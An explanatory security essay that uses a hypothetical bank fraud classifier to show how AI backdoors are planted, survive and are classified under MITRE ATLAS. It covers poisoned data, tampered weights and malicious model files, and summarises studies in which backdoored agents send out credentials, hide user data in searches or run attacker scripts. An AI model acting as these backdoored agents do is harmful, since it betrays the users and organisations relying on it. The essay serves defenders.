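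De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly shifted the teacher's predictions towards the harmful answer, and a student that copied those predictions learned the connection. Up to about 60% of triggered requests produced harmful answers from the students, while students of clean teachers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. The attack works best when the attacker correctly guesses which dataset the developer will use, although a similar one is often enough. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that the kind of material a teacher produces for a student affects which of the teacher's properties the student acquires.

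A student model can also learn a backdoor from the data alone. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, added a short trigger string to the end of 150 of the 3,000 prompts they used for distillation. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, supplying the attacker's response for those 150. Without a teacher, the Llama and Gemma students gave that response to 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. The smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, learned the backdoor only with the help of a backdoored teacher.

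A backdoor that survives copying may respond to more than its original trigger. With the teacher's help, the Qwen student responded to the trigger 95% of the time, but also to 44% of other two-letter strings in the same position. If the bank's new classifier had this fault, it might also pass payments with the code QX-9902, and someone would probably notice the error.

### Access to a machine and influence over an output

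The second half of MITRE's claim is about access, and MITRE's wording on this varies. *Manipulate AI Model*, an older version of the ATLAS entry reproduced in D3FEND, describes the result of manipulating a model as "a persistent change in the system". The definition of Persistence requires access, but a change can persist without giving anyone access.

Malicious code in a model file clearly gives an intruder a lasting foothold. When the bank's server loads the file, the code runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it. The code can connect to the thief's computer, read any file that program can read, and install software that starts with the machine. Nobody has to submit a payment to trigger the code, and the thief can send new instructions the next day. This can happen even if the classifier itself works correctly.

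Altered weights do none of this by themselves. They are numbers the bank's software uses in its calculations, and loading them doesn't run any of the thief's code. The thief can only get payments approved, and would have to retrain the classifier to make it do anything else.

This difference shrinks when the model is an agent, because other software carries out what the model writes. MITRE notes in its description of Lateral Movement that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. Suppose the bank replaces the classifier with an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their accounts and runs scripts on a server. A thief who had altered the agent's weights could put the trigger in a complaint and use all of the agent's permissions.

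Experiments have shown what such an agent might do:

- In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, it sends a file of credentials to the attacker. If the bank changed its passwords and stored the new ones in the same file, the next trigger would send those too.
- In Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, it looks up what it has stored about the user and hides the information in what seems to be a web search. The attacker's server can put the trigger words in its reply, so the backdoor activates again on the next turn without the user typing them.
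- In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, it deletes login keys, changes a password or transfers money, all in a simulated environment.

The command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is the closest to an ordinary foothold. It downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a backdoor planted during pretraining can do things nobody had thought of when it was planted. The attacker also doesn't have to return, because the trigger looks ordinary. An agent working in a folder with the right name would contact the attacker's server by itself, much as installed malware does.

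The researchers counted commands that the model wrote, not computers that it compromised. An AI judge rated 98.5% of the commands set off by the ordinary trigger as working, but all of them would have failed on a server without an internet connection. In general, altered weights give an intruder only the access that the agent has. Zhang and Pei assume an agent that can read stored information about the user and send requests anywhere, and they acknowledge that a strict list of permitted connections reduces the exposure. The bank could therefore end the thief's access by revoking the agent's permissions, even if the backdoor stayed in its weights.

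### Three changes and four ways of cleaning up

Suppose a thief with a stolen password makes one of three changes to compromise the bank's classifier: adding poisoned payments to the stored records, on which the bank then trains its current classifier; altering the finished classifier's weights; or putting malicious code in the classifier's file. The records and the model file are both stored outside the server that runs the classifier (the host). The bank discovers the stolen password but not the change, and it tries each clean-up action separately.

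| Change | Reset credentials | Rebuild the host | Restore the model from a trusted copy | Retrain from the stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rows in the data store | Rows and backdoor remain | Rows and backdoor remain | Backdoor goes, but can return at the next training | Backdoor probably returns |
| Tampered weights | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains once the host reloads the file | Backdoor goes | Backdoor goes if training starts from scratch, but may survive if it starts from the old weights |
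| Malicious code in the model file | Code remains | Code runs again once the host reloads the file | File is clean, but anything the code installed on the host remains | New file should be clean, but anything the code installed on the host remains |

Resetting credentials stops the thief from logging in and making further changes, but it doesn't undo changes already made. Any malicious code running on the host may also be able to collect the new passwords.

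Rebuilding the host, which means wiping the server and reinstalling its software, would remove any program the malicious code had installed. But the bank would then load the same model file and run the code again. The poisoned rows and the tampered weights would also remain unchanged, because they aren't part of the server's software.

Restoring the model from a trusted copy completely undoes tampering with its weights, because every weight returns to its value from before the attack. If the backdoor came from poisoned rows, the restored classifier no longer responds to the code QX-4471, but the rows are still in the records and the next round of training can bring the backdoor back. Restoring the model also requires a clean copy. If the bank had downloaded a model whose publisher unknowingly pretrained it on poisoned text, the publisher's original would contain the backdoor too.

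Retraining has almost the opposite effect. When the bank trains a new classifier from scratch, it discards the tampered weights and uses records that the thief never touched. If the thief did poison the records, retraining on them repeats the attack. The backdoor might not return, since the smallest student in the experiments by Sumit and colleagues failed to learn it from the poisoned examples alone, but the bank couldn't count on that.

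Many companies say "retraining" when they mean fine-tuning the model they already have. The distinction matters if the weights have been tampered with, because fine-tuning starts from those weights. Work by Cui and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning might remove a crude backdoor almost completely but leave a carefully designed one nearly intact.

Malicious code is the only change that spreads from the model file to the host, so the bank needs to restore the file and rebuild the server together. If it only restores the file, the thief's program keeps running on the server and could alter the clean file later, and if it only rebuilds the server, the file infects it again. Poisoned rows require action on both the records and the classifier. A trusted restore is enough for tampered weights.

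### Which changes count as Persistence

Malicious code in a model file meets MITRE's definition of persistence because it survives password resets and server rebuilds and gives an intruder control of a machine. Only the type of file that carries it is specific to machine learning.

Tampered weights meet the definition of Persistence when the model is an agent that can run commands or send data out, and the attacker can get a trigger to it. Tampered weights in the bank's classifier last just as long, but they only let the thief get certain payments approved. That ability counts as access if the word is read broadly, as ATLAS's definition of Initial Access allows. On a narrower reading, the backdoor only resembles Persistence, and AI Attack Staging describes it better.

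Poisoned training data is the hardest case to classify. It can survive when the victim restores the model from a trusted copy, which tampered weights can't, and that is the best argument for MITRE's decision to list Training Data Poisoning under Persistence. But it only gives the intruder a backdoor in the weights, with the same limits as one made by tampering, and only after the victim trains on the data. It lets the intruder regain influence after losing it, much like the altered system images that ATT&CK lists under Persistence.

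An engineer who knew only that the bank had suffered a training-time attack would have predicted the outcomes for poisoned rows very well, suspecting the records, distrusting retraining, and seeing that a restored model was a temporary fix. If the weights had been tampered with instead, the engineer might have searched the records for weeks and found nothing, although retraining from scratch would have solved the problem anyway. If the attack had used malicious code, that knowledge would have badly misled them, because retraining the classifier would have left the thief's program running on the server.

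An analyst who knew only that the attack came under Persistence could correctly predict that all three changes would survive new passwords and a rebuilt server, but not that ordinary fine-tuning could cut a backdoor's success from 100% to 7%, or that quantizing a model could activate a backdoor.

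## What defenders do differently under each classification

How a team classifies an attack can affect which logs it opens, which files it tests and when it stops looking. Suppose, for example, that the bank buys a finished fraud classifier from a supplier in January, trains it further on its own payments in February, and tests and releases it in March. Its engineers keep every version in a model registry, from which the bank's servers load models. In June a customer complains about a transfer they never made. An investigator finds six more fraudulent payments, all with the code QX-4471 in the reference field, and the classifier passed every one. The investigator alerts the security operations team, which watches for intruders, and the machine learning team, which maintains the classifier.

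### The security team looks for an intruder

The security team treats the alert as Persistence, so it assumes someone gained access to its systems. It copies the classifier and the access logs before anyone can replace them, then lists every account that has written to the registry or the stored payments since January. For each account, it checks whether the owner made the changes.

Next the defenders look for anything else the intruder left, mostly in places unrelated to fraud detection. Someone who could overwrite one model could probably overwrite others in the same registry, and might also have created an account or installed a program that starts with the server.

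The main practical benefit of the Persistence label is that it helps defenders decide when to call the intruder evicted, which is their hardest decision. An altered model or dataset remains after the team changes passwords and rebuilds servers, so the team should keep the case open until it has checked every model and dataset that the stolen account could change.

### The machine-learning team looks for the step that went wrong

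The machine-learning team treats the alert as a training-time attack and tries to find which data, training run or base model the flaw came from. It measures the code's attack success rate on known frauds, then repeats the test on every saved version of the model.

| Earliest version in which the code works | Likely source | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's classifier, as bought in January | The supplier's data, training or own suppliers | Other models from the same supplier |
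| The version trained in February | The bank's payments or its training software | Rows containing the code, and who added them |
| The copy now in the registry, but not the version tested in March | Someone changed the file after the test | The registry's access log |
| The copy running on the server, but not the one in the registry | Compression for cheaper hardware, or tampering on the server | The compression step and the server itself |

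The comparison takes little time if the bank has kept its old versions, but it isn't conclusive. A backdoor can be too weak to notice until later training strengthens it, as happened in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The bank would then blame its own February data for the supplier's flaw.

The team would also like to catch the next backdoor before release, which is much harder because the team won't know the trigger. If it knew the trigger was two letters followed by four digits, there would be 6.76 million possibilities. Trying each on 100 frauds would take 676 million classifications, or about 19 hours at 10,000 a second. But if the trigger could be any 18 letters and digits, there would be about 10^28 possibilities, and the trigger might not be in the reference field. A clean test result before release is therefore weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

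The machine-learning team wants to replace the classifier immediately, which could destroy evidence, while the security team wants to preserve it, which would let the thief keep stealing. The bank can avoid this conflict by blocking every payment that contains the code before it reaches the classifier. This gives the teams more time, although the classifier may have other triggers.

Either team could also overlook the seven stolen payments, which the bank's records list as legitimate because the classifier passed them. If the bank trains on recent payments without correcting those labels, it will be training on fraudulent payments that carry the code, much as if the thief had deliberately poisoned the data. Seven rows may be too few to plant a backdoor, but they could help preserve an existing one.

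### ATLAS sorts its defences by stage

MITRE's catalogue uses both teams' approaches. It groups attacks by the adversary's goal, and it tags each of the 37 mitigations in the July 2026 release with the phases of a model's life in which defenders should apply it. The six phases are Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. MITRE also links each mitigation to the techniques it helps against. The table covers five mitigations that matter to the bank.

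| Mitigation | Lifecycle phases | Link to Manipulate AI Model (T0018) | Link to Training Data Poisoning (T0020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation; AI Model Engineering; AI Model Evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation; Monitoring and Maintenance | Only to the sub-technique Poison AI Model | Yes |
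| Validate AI Model (M0008) | AI Model Evaluation; Monitoring and Maintenance | Yes | Yes |
| Code Signing (M0013) | Deployment | Yes | No |
| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | Business and Data Understanding; Data Preparation; AI Model Engineering | No | No |

Control Access means limiting who can reach the model registry, production models and training data. Validate AI Model includes testing for backdoor triggers and watching for data shifts that may indicate poisoning. The choice between T0018 and T0020 matters less than it first seems, because MITRE links both mitigations to each technique. A team that looked up either one would find one defence against intruders and one against a flawed model.

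Other mitigations do depend on which entry a defender looks up. Someone who opens only T0018 will find Code Signing, in which a developer cryptographically signs a file so that others can detect later changes, but won't find Sanitize Training Data without also opening Poison AI Model. Someone who opens only T0020 will find Sanitize Training Data and two record-keeping mitigations, AI Bill of Materials (a list of everything used to build the system) and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, but not Code Signing.

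Verify AI Artifacts is the most surprising omission. It means comparing a file's checksum, a short string computed from its contents, with the one recorded earlier. This is the quickest way to discover that someone has swapped the bank's classifier, yet MITRE links it to neither technique. MITRE lists it instead under AI Supply Chain Compromise and Unsafe AI Artifacts, and so seems to consider only the danger of bad files arriving from outside.

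The phase tags have a similar gap, so they are a poor checklist on their own. If the bank selected Monitoring and Maintenance to find defences for the months after release, it would get Sanitize Training Data and Validate AI Model, but not Control Access, Code Signing or Verify AI Artifacts, the three that make it harder to overwrite a released model unnoticed. The description of Control Access mentions production models, so its tags are probably incomplete.

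MITRE also recommends AI Telemetry Logging, which means recording a deployed model's inputs and outputs. MITRE doesn't link this recommendation to T0018, T0020 or Insert Backdoor Trigger, but the bank used its log of inputs and decisions to find the other six payments, and would use it to find any more.

### Detection rules and coverage maps

Security teams often track their defences on a coverage map, a copy of the matrix in which green boxes mark the techniques they can detect. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK gives them 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics (specific detection logic) for enterprise networks, according to MITRE.

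In *Beyond the Heatmap*, MITRE researcher Feffer (2026) warns against trusting the green boxes, because two organisations can mark the same technique green while having very different abilities to detect it. She proposes counting implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, the registry or the command line. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8.

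The same count would be useful for Manipulate AI Model. The bank's thief could overwrite the file in the registry, change which file the registry marks as current, alter the software that trains the next version, or edit the copy on the server. A rule that detected only overwritten files would miss three of these four methods, but the bank could still colour the whole box green.

Feffer also scores a rule's signals on robustness, which is how hard they are for an adversary to avoid, and precision, which is how well they separate malicious activity from ordinary work. An alert on every write to the registry would be fairly robust but imprecise, because engineers save models there all the time. An alert on QX-4471 would be precise, and more robust than most rules that look for fixed text, because the thief can't choose a new code without altering the model again. But the bank has to know the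 code first.

Her team's calculator reads rules in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, and scores them using event data from Windows computers. It could help with the parts of model manipulation that leave traces in that data, but it would be little use for judging whether the bank could spot a poisoned payment that a contractor delivered in a routine upload.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Feffer works, has published two case studies with similar findings. One covers 144 Sigma analytics. The other covers Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government has linked to China, and reports that high technique coverage can hide gaps in the underlying detections. Both studies are about ATT&CK and Windows. Their reasoning carries over to ATLAS, but they don't measure how well defenders detect poisoned models.

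ATLAS tags on detection rules can also be wrong. *atlas-detect 0.1.0*, a small open-source package, has rules, tagged with ATLAS numbers, that search text for suspicious phrases. The rule tagged T0018 is named "Retrieval Content Crafting (Dev)" and matches phrases about preparing search documents to poison or bias something. The rule tagged T0020 is named "AI Supply Chain Compromise (Dev)" and matches phrases such as "tamper with the model registry". The package lists both under Resource Development, but the July release of ATLAS lists neither there.

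Neither rule inspects a model or a dataset. A thief who overwrote the classifier would have no reason to type the phrase that triggers the rule, but an engineer asking how to prevent tampering with the registry would set it off. A bank that coloured its map from the tags would still mark both techniques green. These rules come from one early version of one package, so they aren't evidence that most published rules are this bad, but they are a good reason to read a rule before counting it.

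Vendors make larger claims for tagging. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI*, a study of backdoored open-source models, maps its techniques to ATLAS and argues that this makes detection and response more effective in existing security programmes. It gives "poisoning, evasion, and artifact modification" as examples of well-defined tactics, but only evasion resembles the name of an ATLAS tactic. Supporting the claim of better detection would require a comparison with teams that don't use the mapping. A smaller benefit is that a shared vocabulary may well help a security team discuss an unfamiliar attack.

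Maturity labels could also distort priorities. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. If the bank displayed only Realized techniques, it would still see T0018 and T0020 but not Poison AI Model, the entry closest to what happened to its classifier, because that technique is only Demonstrated.

### Comparisons with other frameworks

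The bank might consider a different framework. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares sixteen, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The researchers used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, had a specialist review them, and scored each framework on a three-point scale. No framework covered the majority of any of the nine threat categories. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on development and operation.

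Those results seem to contradict each other, unless 65.3% is the average score as a share of the maximum. That would be 1.96 out of 3, just below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, so the percentages would overstate coverage.

The comparison helps little with backdoors in a purchased classifier. Nguyen and colleagues looked for threats that don't arise with a single model, and none of their nine categories is devoted to the supply chain. ATLAS's low score is for problems the bank doesn't have, so the bank shouldn't count it against ATLAS.

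ATLAS is fairly detailed on supply chains, with six sub-techniques under AI Supply Chain Compromise. Two newer techniques under Defense Evasion concern trust. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation, an adversary builds a credible record of harmless releases, and in AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, the adversary then publishes a malicious update. A bank that tested only a supplier's first version would miss that update.

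Defenders can also use ATLAS and the lifecycle together. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) maps ATLAS techniques to the phases of MLOps, the practice of running data preparation, training, release and monitoring as one connected process. According to the survey, a single misconfiguration in that process can lead to both stolen credentials and poisoned training data. At the bank, different teams would handle these two problems, even though they had the same cause.

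### A model poisoned before purchase

Now suppose the supplier's classifier already contained the backdoor in January. A security team that watched only for Persistence would see one write to the registry, the approved upload by the bank's own engineer. After the complaint, it would find no intruder in the logs. It could correctly conclude that nobody had broken in, then close the case with the backdoor still in place. The remedy is to stop using the model, since there is no intruder to evict.

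The usual defences against intruders wouldn't help. Access controls keep out people who don't have permission, but the engineer had it. Code signing would confirm only that the file was what the supplier had signed. MITRE claims only that signing shows nobody has manipulated the model "after signing took place".

The ATLAS entries for publishing poisoned models and for supply-chain compromise describe the attack well, and T0018 itself links to Validate AI Model. The team's mistake would be to treat the Persistence column as a complete list of the ways a bad model can end up in use. The machine-learning team would do better, because its test of the January version would find the problem once somebody knew the code.

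### A model swapped in the registry

Suppose instead that the supplier's model and the February data were clean and the classifier passed every test in March, but in May a thief used a stolen password to replace the classifier's file in the registry. Trend Micro has contributed a case study to ATLAS about a similar attack on a model hosted in a cloud container.

A machine-learning team that checked only the training process would search the February payments for the code and find nothing. It might train a new classifier as a precaution and upload it over the altered one. The thefts would stop and the team would believe it had fixed the problem, but the thief would still have the password and could replace the new classifier the following week. If nobody had copied the altered file, the team would also have destroyed the best evidence of what happened.

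NIST would still count this as a training-time attack, but the team wouldn't know from that label to compare the file in use with the one it tested, which takes seconds. The bank should keep the recorded checksum somewhere the registry's users can't edit, since a thief who can replace the model might otherwise replace the checksum too.

None of the works discussed here compared how teams using different labels responded to the same incident, so the bank would have to test its own teams. MITRE's AI Red Team mitigation, added in July 2026, suggests suitable exercises: substituting a model, putting poisoned records into a data pipeline, and bringing in an untrusted model through the normal purchasing route. The bank would have to write the details itself. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has guidance for imitating attacks, but the initial scenario they mention is prompt injection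 against company chatbots. In a useful exercise, neither team would know beforehand whether the backdoor was already in the classifier when it arrived or was added in the registry.
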